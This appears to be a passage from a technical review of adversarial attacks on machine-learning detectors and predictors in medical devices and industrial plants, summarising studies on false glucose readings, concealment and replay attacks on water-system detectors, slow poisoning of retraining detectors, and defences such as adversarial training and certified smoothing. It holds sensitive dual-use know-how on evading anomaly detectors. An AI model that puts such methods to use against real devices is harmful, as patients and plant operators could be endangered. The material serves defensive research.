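People with type 1 diabetes can wear a continuous glucose monitor, which sends a reading to their phone about every five minutes. An app can use these readings to predict glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead and recommend a dose of insulin. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues tested the effect of altering the readings on their way to the app.

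One experiment tried to make a neural network predict high glucose when a patient's true level was normal or low, using eight weeks of data from six patients. The intended target, a commercial app, does not disclose its model, so the experiment attacked a published network that performs the same task. The attacker did not know the network's internals and could change only the glucose readings, but could see other data on the phone, such as meals and insulin doses.

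The false readings had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL if the patient was fasting, or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. A normal reading of 90 mg/dL therefore had to rise by at least 35 mg/dL if the patient was fasting, or by at least 90 mg/dL after a meal. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| True glucose level | Situation | Most resistant patient | Least resistant patient |
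|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients' richer histories produced models that were harder to attack.

These results are less surprising than the ECG ones, because a network that receives high readings should predict high glucose. A person looking at the same readings would probably make the same mistake. The experiment mainly shows how much the system depends on its sensor.

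An anomaly detector could check each reading before it reaches the network. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 patients. A simple detector trained on all of them missed many false readings from a patient whose glucose was often high anyway. A detector based on a generative adversarial network missed none.

### Sepsis and mortality models

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train better detectors, extended the attacks to models that predict sepsis and death. The attacker changed one reading for each model, with either black-box or white-box knowledge. For sepsis, the false heart rates were between 120 and 140 beats per minute. For mortality, the false pacemaker rates were between 150 and 200. The highest genuine pacemaker rate in the data was 130, so a fixed limit at that value would have caught all the false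 ones.

The study gives attack success rates only for the glucose model, so it does not show how often the attacks changed the sepsis and mortality predictions. Detectors trained in the usual way, on normal data from all patients, caught an average of 65% of the false readings among the patients most affected by the attacks. This figure overstates how well the detectors would work in practice, because four of the five had thresholds low enough to flag about half of their own training data, and because the attacker did not try to avoid detection.

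### Attacks on the anomaly detector itself

An attacker who knows about an anomaly detector also has to keep the anomaly score below its threshold. The ECG experiments do not show how hard this is. A tiny alteration can change a classifier's output if the recording lies close to the boundary between two diagnoses. To keep an autoencoder from flagging an abnormal rhythm, the attacker must remove much of the reconstruction error, which may take a larger alteration.

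In *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*, Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a detector for vital signs. They trained a model of normal behaviour on one person's readings from eight sensor channels, including heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. The model predicts the next readings, and a second, supervised network checks the prediction errors for signs of tampering.

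The experiments used five kinds of false data, most of them introduced gradually to avoid a sudden jump. For four kinds, the attacker knew how the signals normally behave but had no access to the model. These changes reached 2 to 3 standard deviations. For the fifth, the attacker had a copy of the normal behaviour model and replaced the true readings with its predictions plus a constant error of 1.5 standard deviations.

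Across all five kinds, the detector had an F1 of 94.3% and wrongly flagged 3.6% of normal windows. PCA and an isolation forest had F1 scores about 34 points lower and wrongly flagged 9.2% and 35.1%, respectively. But the test included only 15 attacks, three of each kind, and the second network had trained on the same five kinds. With a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, if one window in 1,000 contained false data, fewer than 3% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every such window.

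The attacker with a copy of the model could probably have done better by sending the model's predictions without the constant error. This would leave almost no prediction error, and the healthy-looking readings could hide a real emergency. Such small errors might look suspicious, but the experiment did not test this. Alkhammash and colleagues accept that a fully informed attacker could in theory avoid detection, but they think attackers could not do this in practice.

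### Signals that should agree

Readings from the same patient are related, so an attacker who ignores those relationships may be easy to detect. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) notes that altering a raw ECG often produces a waveform that a heart would not produce. Even if the altered ECG looks realistic, it can conflict with readings from other sensors.

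*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks on patient monitors, includes a simple check for consistency between sensors. It compares the heart rate from the ECG with the pulse rate from a light sensor on the skin, and checks that a pulse follows each heartbeat within 80 to 600 milliseconds. This check could detect an attack that altered only the ECG's timing, but it might miss one that controlled both sensors. It might also miss the small changes Han and colleagues made to the ECG, because they can change a diagnosis without changing the timing of the heartbeats.

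Simulated attacks can also be easier to detect than real ones for reasons unrelated to the signals. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* places its attacks in clean stretches before a monitor's alarm, while real medical events come after it. It warns that a detector could learn to use this timing instead of recognising the attack.

### From a false reading to a wrong dose

Suppose a patient's glucose is 100 mg/dL, but false readings lead a model to predict 220. If the target is 120 and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by about 50, the app will recommend two units. The patient's glucose could then fall dangerously low, which can cause a coma or death.

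A cap on insulin doses would reduce the harm from a false glucose reading. Rejecting implausible readings would not help, because 220 is a plausible level for someone with diabetes. A low-glucose alarm might not sound if it relied on the same false readings. Repeating the measurement helps only if the new result reaches the app by a route the attacker does not control. A finger-prick test could work, since the attacker in the glucose experiments could not alter its results.

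In the system Elnawawy and colleagues studied in 2025, the patient must approve each dose before the pump delivers it. In a 2026 paper, they warn that a plausible false reading may seem reasonable to a patient who is short of time. These experiments used stored data, so they cannot show how often a patient would notice a false reading.

Hospital staff can check a reading by taking a pulse by hand or repeating a blood test. But Elnawawy and colleagues argued in 2024 that clinicians may miss a wrong prediction, because readings vary widely from patient to patient and staff in an emergency may not know the patient's history.

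*GlucOS* (2024), a design for secure insulin delivery, guards against a malicious or deceived prediction model but assumes that nobody has tampered with the glucose sensor or the pump.

### Weak links around real devices

Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, examined 15 US-approved devices that use machine learning. They judged 11 susceptible to false data, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death.

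Many of the weak points they list are in the equipment around the model, such as glucose meters, portable heart monitors, cameras, phones and wireless connections. For d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses, they identified possible weaknesses in a compatible glucose meter, the phone's operating system and the connections between the meter, the cloud server and the model. A manufacturer could therefore secure its own software and still receive false readings through another company's product.

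Mitra and colleagues identified the 11 devices by matching published attacks on similar models with known flaws in compatible equipment, not by successfully attacking each device. They had to guess the type of model in at least seven of the 15 devices. They also used a language model to outline a hypothetical scenario in which false readings lead d-Nav to recommend too much insulin.

Medical devices already receive bad data without an attacker. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse event reports involving devices with machine learning from 2015 to 2024, of which 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. About 61% concerned poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or missed diagnoses. The reports do not establish what caused each event, but they suggest that checking inputs would be useful even if attacks are rare.

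These experiments assume that the attacker already has access, so it is hard to judge from them how rare attacks are. In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system, although security problems had already led to pacemaker recalls. The automated insulin systems on the market in April 2025 did not use machine learning, so a deceived neural network could not yet control their pumps. Mitra and colleagues expected some of these systems to adopt machine learning in the near future.

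## Attack experiments on industrial detectors

Most of the attacks on patient data targeted models that diagnose or predict, whereas the industrial experiments targeted anomaly detectors, mainly in small water plants built for security research.

These experiments use two kinds of manipulation, and a good result against one is weak evidence about the other. False data in general are any readings that replace the true ones, such as a copy of yesterday's. Optimised data are false readings chosen to keep the anomaly score low. In the earlier three-sensor example, a turbine with a hot bearing scored 1.68 against a threshold of 0.5. If an attacker who controls only the bearing sensor reports 0.9, a healthy value from a busy hour, the score falls only to 0.99 and still raises an alarm, because that temperature doesn't fit the low power output. An attacker who knows the model can work out that −0.2,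 which is also plausible on its own, fits best. That value lowers the score to 0.18, so there is no alarm.

### Hiding an attack on a water system

In two studies from 2019, the attacker first disturbs the physical process, for example by making a tank overflow, and then falsifies the readings sent to the detector. The pump and valve controllers can receive different readings, so the false data only have to look normal.

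*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests three attacks on an autoencoder, using data from the simulated BATADAL water network and the WADI testbed. The white-box attacker knew the detector and its threshold. The black-box attacker had recorded normal data from the plant but knew only that the detector used deep learning, and could not test readings on it without risking an alarm. The third attacker replayed healthy readings from the same hour on an earlier day. The table gives the detector's recall over the moments when the process was under attack.

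| Signals the attacker controls | Method | BATADAL (43 signals) | WADI (82 signals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those of one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those of one controller | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those of one controller | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |

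An attacker who controls every signal can evade the detector without knowing how it works by replaying data recorded during normal operation. If the attacker controls fewer signals, the replayed readings can contradict the true ones, and optimisation becomes more useful. On WADI, the white-box attacker cut recall to 0.12 by manipulating four of the 82 sensors.

Replay can help an attacker who controls only a few signals. On WADI, it could lower recall with as few as three, and on BATADAL, replaying one controller's sensors also lowered recall. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases the number of alarms unless the attacker controls about 95% of the signals, which fits one of their BATADAL tests, where replay helped the attacker only with at least 40 of the 43 signals. The 95% figure is not a general rule, so operators shouldn't rely on it.

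The black-box attacker needed little information. With only 5% of the normal data (16 hours of recordings on WADI), the attacker still reduced the detector's recall to 0.24. When the attacker could read and change only one controller's sensors, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. The same false data also reduced the recall of two other kinds of neural network on BATADAL.

Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and disturbed the plant five times, for one to 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five disturbances when the readings were left unaltered, but none when they were falsified to hide the disturbance. This shows that an attacker can compute convincing readings fast enough to use on a running plant. However, the attacker in this test controlled all the signals, and the researchers simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the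 network.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) set the harder goal of keeping an attack hidden for its entire duration. They used recordings of 34 attacks on the SWaT water-treatment testbed and a recurrent network that predicts the next reading of each signal.

| Signals monitored | Attacks detected at first | Attacks then hidden | Average signals falsified |
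|---|---|---|---|
| 12 continuous sensors | 24 of 34 | 23 of 24 | 2.87 |
| 26 sensors and equipment states | 29 of 34 | 27 of 29 | 3.74 |

Attacks that disturbed many signals were harder to hide. With the 12 continuous sensors, the attacker had to falsify an average of 1.4 sensors when fewer than six had caused alarms, and 5.63 when six or more had. Replay was much less efficient. With 26 signals, it required falsifying an average of 10.26 and failed to hide six attacks.

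This attacker knew the whole detector and, for most attacks, how the plant would behave during the attack, apart from random sensor noise. The three attacks that stayed visible did so because of that noise. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a new detector with the same design and data, 18 of the 23 hidden attacks also evaded it with continuous sensors, but only 15 of the 27 did with all 26 signals. Retraining alone therefore gave some protection, but not enough to rely on.

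The detector summed its prediction errors over ten time steps. Urbina and colleagues had found that such running totals limit the harm an attacker can do while avoiding detection, but their reasoning applies when the false readings cause the harm. Here the attacker causes the harm separately, so a low anomaly score does not limit that harm.

### When the controller receives the same false reading

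*Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) studies an attacker who has to send the same false readings to the detector and the controller. To drain a tank, for example, the attacker might make the level sensor report too much water so that the controller stops the inflow. The reading must be wrong enough to mislead the controller but normal enough to pass the detector.

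The attacker had white-box knowledge and could change the reading by any amount. When the detector monitored only the falsified level sensor, the attack succeeded in theory, keeping the reading high enough to drain the tank without raising an alarm. With one more sensor in the model, the optimised readings still passed the detector but no longer caused the tank to drain. Autoencoders gave the same result. For some other attacks, the search failed even against a model of a single sensor.

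Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical laws and the controller's logic tightly limit what an attacker can do. That is plausible, since a false water level has to agree with the true inflow. But a failed search for harmful readings that evade the detector doesn't prove that none exist. They also acknowledge that they tested only attacks already in the data, and that a real plant might respond differently from their model.

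The detector in this experiment was protected because the attacker had to achieve two conflicting aims with one set of readings. Detectors are not necessarily safe when an attacker controls only a few sensors, since falsifying about three signals was usually enough in the SWaT experiments.

Which attacker is more realistic depends on the plant. Kravchik and Shabtai argue in later work that sensors spread over a large area are easier to reach than a protected network between the controllers and the control room. But someone who has broken into the computer that runs the detector could change the detector's input without touching a sensor.

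### Slow poisoning of a detector that keeps retraining

When a detector keeps retraining on recent data, an attacker who controls a sensor can gradually shift its readings until the detector accepts a value that would once have caused an alarm. Two studies from 2020 tested this on SWaT data and reached opposite conclusions.

Both attacks assumed a white-box attacker who also knew when the detector would be retrained. The detector was an autoencoder that retrained only on data that had not caused an alarm, so every false reading had to pass as normal when it arrived. The poisoned detector also had to avoid raising alarms on genuine healthy data, since a burst of false alarms could expose the attacker.

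In February 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai reported in *Can't Boil This Frog* that the autoencoder resisted all ten attacks they tried to prepare. Weakened versions of four attacks succeeded at first, but adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of them, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth. In tests on artificial signals, a large shift required more poisoned data than the detector had originally trained on.

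In December, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tested the same two general methods on seven simulated SWaT attacks, with an attacker who controlled a single sensor. This time most of the attacks succeeded. When the autoencoder processed two time steps at once, the more successful method made it accept all seven attacks, using one to 11 poisoned samples. With 30 time steps, it still accepted six, but the attacker needed five to 39 samples. The other method succeeded on six attacks with two time steps and four with 30.

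The two studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to identify the reason for the reversal, but the attacks were probably part of it. Many of the recorded attacks in the February study pushed a sensor far outside its training range, in one case to 1.8 times the highest value in training. The December study applied similar changes to healthy recordings and scaled the data differently. The December study's thresholds also varied between attacks, and Kravchik and colleagues found that a lower threshold made poisoning harder.

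The December result deserves more weight on whether poisoning is possible, because one working attack is enough to prove it, but it doesn't show that poisoning is easy in practice. If an attacker can add only one poisoned sample per retraining, 39 samples would take about nine months at a plant that retrains weekly. Kravchik and colleagues note that normal changes in the plant could undo the poisoning over a long period, and that a human operator might notice it.

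### Standard image attacks on time-series detectors

The attacks on water systems try to hide anomalies, whereas those in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) mostly caused large numbers of false alarms. Tariq, Le and Woo used the gradient-sign method and a stronger version that takes many small steps, both developed for images. They could change each reading by at most 0.1 standard deviations.

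The researchers attacked three detectors: one on artificial data, one on NASA spacecraft and server data, and one that the Korea Aerospace Research Institute used to monitor a satellite. The paper's abstract also mentions power plants, but the plant data were private, so the researchers used artificial data instead.

On the satellite data, the stronger white-box attack raised prediction errors in all ten subsystems, by a factor of about 42 in two of them. The errors then always exceeded the threshold, so the detector flagged everything. Attacks built on a simpler substitute model, without access to the real one, also raised the errors in every subsystem, though by less.

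Small changes add up over many readings, as the gradient-sign formula predicts. A standard attack causes false alarms because it increases the model's error and therefore the anomaly score. To hide a real fault, an attacker must lower the score, which is often harder.

| Data | F1 before | F1 after, white-box | F1 after, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| NASA rover (MSL) | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
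| NASA satellite (SMAP) | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| Servers (SMD) | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The F1 scores are less informative than the prediction errors. Tariq and colleagues report an F1 of 0.50 for the attacked satellite detector, but a detector that flags everything has an ordinary F1 of about 0.02 when 1% of the data are anomalous. The high pre-attack scores on the NASA and server data also resemble those that point adjustment produces.

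The experiment assumed that an attacker could alter every sensor and ignored the physical relationships between them. In a plant, a simple consistency check might catch such changes. Even so, the detector's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system. When Tariq and colleagues wrote their paper, the system was offline while the developers looked for a defence.

### The Argonne experiments

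Recent studies of reactor data test detectors on false data in general, so their detection rates don't measure how well a detector would perform against an attacker who had optimised the data to evade it.

*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, December 2025) reports 300 experiments at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers used 30 days of recordings from 214 sensors and control settings on a test loop that circulates hot liquid sodium, as some advanced reactors would, but contains no nuclear material. They altered copies of the recordings using 15 attack scenarios at five levels of severity, and ran four detectors on each combination. *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework* (2026), another account of the work, describes 12 scenarios and 243 experiments.

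| Detector | What it looks for | Mean AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | Sudden shifts in simple statistics | 0.785 | 0.721–0.849 |
| Recurrent network | Unusual sequences | 0.636 | 0.598–0.674 |
| Dependency analysis | Broken relationships between sensors | 0.621 | 0.587–0.655 |
| Autoencoder | High reconstruction error | 0.580 | 0.542–0.618 |

The simplest approach was clearly the best, as in several of the benchmark tests. The autoencoder did only slightly better than guessing. Its score was the largest reconstruction error among 214 sensors, so one noisy signal could have hidden a real change elsewhere. This might partly explain its poor result.

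Detection also depended on the type of manipulation. Averaged over the detectors, the AUC was 0.903 when the false data broke physical relationships, 0.812 for temperature spikes and 0.643 for replayed data. It was only 0.592 when the attack gradually made readings less precise and added noise, which resembles a sensor ageing naturally.

These averages include changes that hardly altered the data. At the lowest severity, the delay attack shifted readings by 0.3 seconds, far less than the 30 seconds between the values the detectors received. The mildest temperature spike was at most 0.1 °C and lasted 36 seconds. Missing such a change would rarely matter, so the mean AUC probably understates how well the detectors catch harmful manipulations of the same kinds.

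In most scenarios, Blakely and colleagues found little connection between the severity of an attack and how easy it was to detect. In two scenarios, more severe attacks were harder to detect. The AUC in individual experiments ranged from 0 to 1. An AUC of 0 means the detector scored all the altered data as more normal than the genuine data. This can happen when a manipulation makes a signal smoother or more regular, as with the stuck sensor described earlier.

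The attacks were also weaker than a determined attacker's might be, because nobody adjusted them to evade the four detectors. Change-point detection did especially well against sudden changes. An attacker who knew the plant used it could introduce the same false values slowly, which might change the study's ranking of the detectors.

### Replayed signals at the PUR-1 reactor

The Purdue University group that studied faulty sensors at PUR-1 also tested replayed signals. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network only on data from normal operation and used its prediction errors to detect replayed data. Their method also identifies which signals are false and distinguishes falsification from ordinary faults. They report an accuracy above 93% and a false-positive rate below 1%.

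A false-alarm rate just under 1% could still be too high for continuous use. The reactor's system records a value every second, so if the rate applies to single readings, there could be more than 800 false alarms a day. A delay-timer would remove some of them.

Dahm and colleagues treat a false reading as undetectable if it is close enough to the true one, and argue that such a change would do no harm. That is reasonable for a copied signal that happens to match the true one, but it doesn't cover an optimised attack, in which a reading can be far from the truth and still fit the model's predictions, as in the power-grid attack described earlier.

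In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) replaced some of the signals in recordings of emergency reactor shutdowns with readings from steady operation, so that an operator would believe the reactor was still at high power. The Stuxnet malware used recorded normal data for a similar purpose.

A replay attack repeated 20 seconds of old data five times, and the number of replayed signals was increased from one to six, out of nine. An autoencoder, combined with a method for explaining its errors, identified the number of false signals and the duration of the attack with at least 95% accuracy.

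Vasili and colleagues deliberately left the other three signals unaltered so that the detector could compare them with the false readings. These signals show whether each control rod is moving in, moving out or staying still, so they could contradict the false readings during a shutdown. An attacker who controlled all nine signals could remove that contradiction. On the simulated water network, replaying every signal reduced the detector's recall to zero. The PUR-1 detector might still pick up the joins between the repeated 20-second sections, but Vasili and colleagues did not test that.

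### Turbines and data-centre drives

None of these experiments attacked a wind-turbine detector or a drive-failure predictor, so they offer only indirect evidence about either.

A wind farm's supervisory system gathers readings from many turbines, so an intruder could gain the kind of access that Erba and colleagues assumed. But hiding a worn bearing would take much longer than hiding an attack on a water system. The disturbances in the live WADI test lasted at most 22 minutes, while a bearing can take months to fail, and the false readings would have to follow every change in wind and temperature during that time. Causing false alarms would probably be easier, since a short burst of false readings could be enough to make an operator stop a healthy turbine.

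An attacker might not need optimisation to hide a failing drive. Many drives fail with their main error counters still at zero, so a false record of zeros would look ordinary. But someone who can rewrite a drive's health data may also be able to delete the files on it, which would make hiding the failure pointless. Triggering false warnings on many healthy drives could be a more useful attack, because an operator might replace drives or move data unnecessarily. An experiment to test this would need to specify which counters the attacker can change and how the operator responds to a sudden rise in warnings.

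## Tests of defences

Adversarial training, the most direct defence against altered inputs, uses them as training data. Drive-failure researchers adopted the idea to get more out of scarce failures, but here the aim is to resist an attacker. The training program looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average of [ max L(x + δ; θ) ], with every value in δ between −ε and ε

where L is the loss, δ is the change and ε is the most that any single value may move.

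### Why healthy data are not enough

Developers who have only healthy data can train a model to resist attacks that force false alarms, but not attacks that hide failures. For false alarms, they can alter healthy readings to raise their anomaly scores and train the model to keep those scores low. For hidden failures, they would have to disguise faulty readings and train the model to keep the scores high, but they have no faulty readings to disguise. Training on altered healthy readings could even make missed failures more likely, because a model that learns to accept them may accept a wider range of readings overall.

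Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, tested this on photographs of three industrial products. Their white-box attacker could change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, raising the anomaly scores of sound products and lowering those of defective ones. This can rank sound products as more anomalous than defective ones, so AUC can fall far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

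| Detector | AUC, unaltered images | AUC, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 0.928 | 0.117 |
| FastFlow with adversarial training | 0.919 | 0.049 |
| CFA | 0.943 | 0.152 |
| CFA with adversarial training | 0.884 | 0.264 |

In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) found similar results with six other detectors on four datasets, allowing changes of up to 8 steps. After adversarial training, the AUC under attack was still only 0.05 to 0.27. The training also made the detectors worse on unaltered images. On MVTec AD, a widely used collection of photographs of industrial products and materials, the AUC of GLASS, a leading detector, fell from 0.999 to 0.842.

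### Artificial anomalies

Outlier exposure adds examples of anomalies to the training data, either real ones from another source or artificial ones. PatchGuard makes its own by damaging normal images. It estimates which part of the image shows the object, since a distorted background would not be a defect. It then places a rectangle there, with sides 5% to 30% as long as the image's, and distorts only the area inside it. The rectangle's position shows which parts of the image are damaged, so PatchGuard can train a network to score each small patch as normal or abnormal. Adversarial training then covers both the normal and the damaged images.

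| Test images | PatchGuard, unaltered | PatchGuard, attacked | GLASS, unaltered | GLASS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial (MVTec AD) | 0.881 | 0.711 | 0.999 | 0.067 |
| Industrial (VisA) | 0.885 | 0.743 | 0.988 | 0.072 |
| Head CT scans | 0.973 | 0.904 | 0.947 | 0.087 |
| Brain MRI scans | 0.943 | 0.810 | 0.957 | 0.072 |
| Average of eight datasets | 0.893 | 0.741 | 0.981 | 0.074 |

This is good evidence of a real improvement, because the attacker had full knowledge of the network and directly targeted its anomaly score. PatchGuard's AUC on MVTec AD also stayed at or above 0.69 under five other attack methods. GLASS had no adversarial training in this comparison, but even with it, its AUC on the attacked MVTec AD images was only 0.267. Part of PatchGuard's advantage comes from an extra training term that makes the network spread its attention over more of the image. Without that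 term, its AUC on the attacked MVTec AD images was 0.607.

The loss of accuracy affects every user, including those who are never attacked. On average across the eight datasets, PatchGuard gives a normal image a higher anomaly score than an anomalous one in about 11% of random pairs, compared with 2% for GLASS. At the same recall, PatchGuard would therefore usually raise more false alarms.

The artificial defects may also differ from real ones. Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, trained a classifier on artificial defects and tested it on real ones, with no attacker involved. It reached an AUC of 0.995 on the textures in MVTec AD but only 0.70 on reusable factory containers, which show wear and discolouration even without defects. Training on a tenth of the available real defects raised the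 AUC on the containers to 0.88. Three anomaly detectors that generate artificial defects during training scored 0.87 to 0.90 on the containers, so such defects can help even if they look unrealistic. Still, PatchGuard's benchmark scores may overstate how well it would work in a factory, and none of its tests used sensor readings over time.

### Training on the patients least affected by attack

*ROAST*, the 2026 study by Elnawawy and colleagues, applies outlier exposure to patient data. Its premise is that some patients' readings vary so much that a detector trained on all patients learns to accept a very broad range of readings as normal, including false ones. ROAST therefore trains the detector only on the patients whose data an attack affects least.

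To find them, it simulates an attack on each patient and calculates the impact at each moment:

R(t) = S · (x′(t) − x(t))²

Here x is the true reading, x′ is the false one, and S is a weight for how strongly that reading is linked to the predicted outcome. A clustering method splits the patients into two groups by how R changes over time, and ROAST keeps the group with the lower typical impact. The experiments altered only one kind of reading in each dataset, so S was the same for all patients. The "least affected" patients are therefore those whose readings the attack changed least, who may not be those it would have harmed least medically. The detector then trains on equal amounts of genuine data and simulated attacks from this group.

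| Prediction | Patients kept for training | Largest gain in recall, black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose level | 3 of 12 | 27.8% |
| Death | 889 of 13,000 | 89.8% |
| Sepsis | 11,299 of 40,336 | 3.1% |

The study's four attacks were a black-box search method, the gradient-sign method and two stronger white-box methods. Its five detectors were a nearest-neighbour method, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around normal data), a detector based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), Deep SVDD and an autoencoder. The main results cover only the first three detectors and two of the attacks. ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% against the black-box attack and 3.93% against the gradient-sign attack, compared with training on all patients' genuine data. These are relative gains, so a 16.2% gain would raise recall from 0.50 to 0.58.

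The support vector machine's 89.8% gain on the mortality data accounts for much of the black-box average of 16.2%. If that is a plain average over the nine combinations of detector and dataset, the other eight gained about 7% on average. The GAN detector already had the highest recall on two of the datasets and gained nothing on them, although it trained much faster on the smaller group.

Precision fell in only one of the nine black-box combinations, by 5%. Against the gradient-sign attack, however, the nearest-neighbour detector's precision dropped from 0.60 to 0.39, which means about 1.5 false alarms for each correct one instead of 0.7. Its recall rose by 9.9%, the largest gain of any detector against that attack.

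Elnawawy and colleagues ran further checks with all five detectors and all four attacks. Average recall for the patients most affected by attack rose from 0.65 to 0.71, so leaving them out of the training data did not reduce their protection. But against one of the stronger white-box attacks, which takes many small gradient steps, ROAST's recall was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for training on all patients with simulated attacks included.

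In all of these tests, the attacker tried to mislead the prediction model without knowing that a detector would check the readings. An informed attacker could search for readings that mislead the model and also keep the anomaly score low, guided by the gradients of the GAN detector, Deep SVDD or the autoencoder. The attacker might accept a smaller error in the predicted glucose level to avoid detection. Elnawawy and colleagues accept that recall could then fall, and their study does not show whether any of ROAST's gain would remain or how much harm an informed attacker could still do. In the water-system tests by Erba and colleagues, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector greatly reduced its recall.

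### Filters that remove the attack and the fault

Another defence is to clean each input before the detector scores it. One method adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. This can remove an attacker's changes, but it can also repair the defect that the detector is supposed to find. Cao and colleagues tested this method with the CFA detector on MVTec AD. With light cleaning, the AUC was 0.932 on unaltered images but 0.227 under attack. Heavier cleaning raised the AUC under attack to 0.532 but lowered it to 0.787 on unaltered images.

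*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) applies a filter to an autoencoder's code, which for an image is a grid with a list of numbers at each position. The filter replaces each list with a multiple of one learned pattern, then rebuilds the grid of multiples from eight learned maps. Because the pattern and maps come from normal images, the filter removes most of an attacker's change and most of any defect. Removing the defect helps detection, because the decoder then produces something close to a normal image, and the anomaly score compares this with the original input. A defective image should therefore still score high.

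Combined with adversarial training, the filter raised the AUC under attack from 0.051 to 0.706 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.357 for adversarial training alone. On MVTec AD, the filter raised it only from 0.032 to 0.243, which is far worse than guessing. Lo and colleagues had shrunk every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which may have erased small defects.

They also tried two attacks designed around the filter, and neither did more damage than the ordinary white-box attack. Most defences are tested less thoroughly, but these results do not rule out stronger attacks. When other groups later tested the method on MVTec AD, its AUC under attack was even lower, at 0.160 for Cao and colleagues and 0.106 for Nafez and colleagues, who allowed larger changes.

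Cao and colleagues' own detector, AdvRAD, uses the diffusion model itself to reconstruct the image without the attack or the defect, then measures how far the result is from the input. On MVTec AD, its AUC was 0.939 on unaltered images and 0.811 under attack, compared with 0.992 and 0.002 for CFA. AdvRAD adds different random noise each time, which can mislead an attacker who relies on a single gradient, so Cao and colleagues also tested an attack that averages over many runs. On VisA, this attack lowered the mean AUC from 0.813 to 0.739, and the AUC for pictures of cashews from 0.724 to 0.512.

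### Guarantees from random noise

Tests can show only that particular attacks failed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the detector's decision. The usual method, randomised smoothing, runs the detector on many noisy copies of an input and replaces the original score with a typical one, such as the median.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an attacker makes a change of total size r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The new median score must then lie between two percentiles of the noisy scores for the unaltered input:

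lower = Φ(−r/σ)  and  upper = Φ(r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 31st percentile of a faulty turbine's scores is above the threshold, no change of that size or smaller can hide the fault.

Liu and colleagues extended this guarantee to dynamic time warping, a distance measure that tolerates small shifts in time. They used 1,000 noisy copies of each input, so that each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. Across the three detectors they tested, between 11% and 99.9% of inputs received a certificate, depending on the detector and the data. The highest share went to a detector with an F1 score of 0.003 on credit-card data. A detector that never raised an alarm would earn a certificate for every input, so the share means little without a measure of accuracy.

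The certified changes are also small. For one detector on a series from the UCR archive, the average certified size was 0.177 over a window of 50 readings. Spread evenly, that is 0.025 per reading, a twentieth of the standard deviation of the noise the method adds. In a separate test with a larger attack on this series, smoothing kept F1 at 0.948, while the undefended detector fell to 0.084. Those F1 scores use point adjustment, so they probably overstate how well the detector would work.

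More noise allows larger certificates but can hide the anomaly. Cao and colleagues smoothed AdvRAD on pictures of bottles. With a noise standard deviation of 0.125, the AUC was 0.999 without an attack and guaranteed to be at least 0.920 for changes of total size 0.1. Doubling the noise lowered the AUC without an attack to 0.665.

### A detector of altered radiology images

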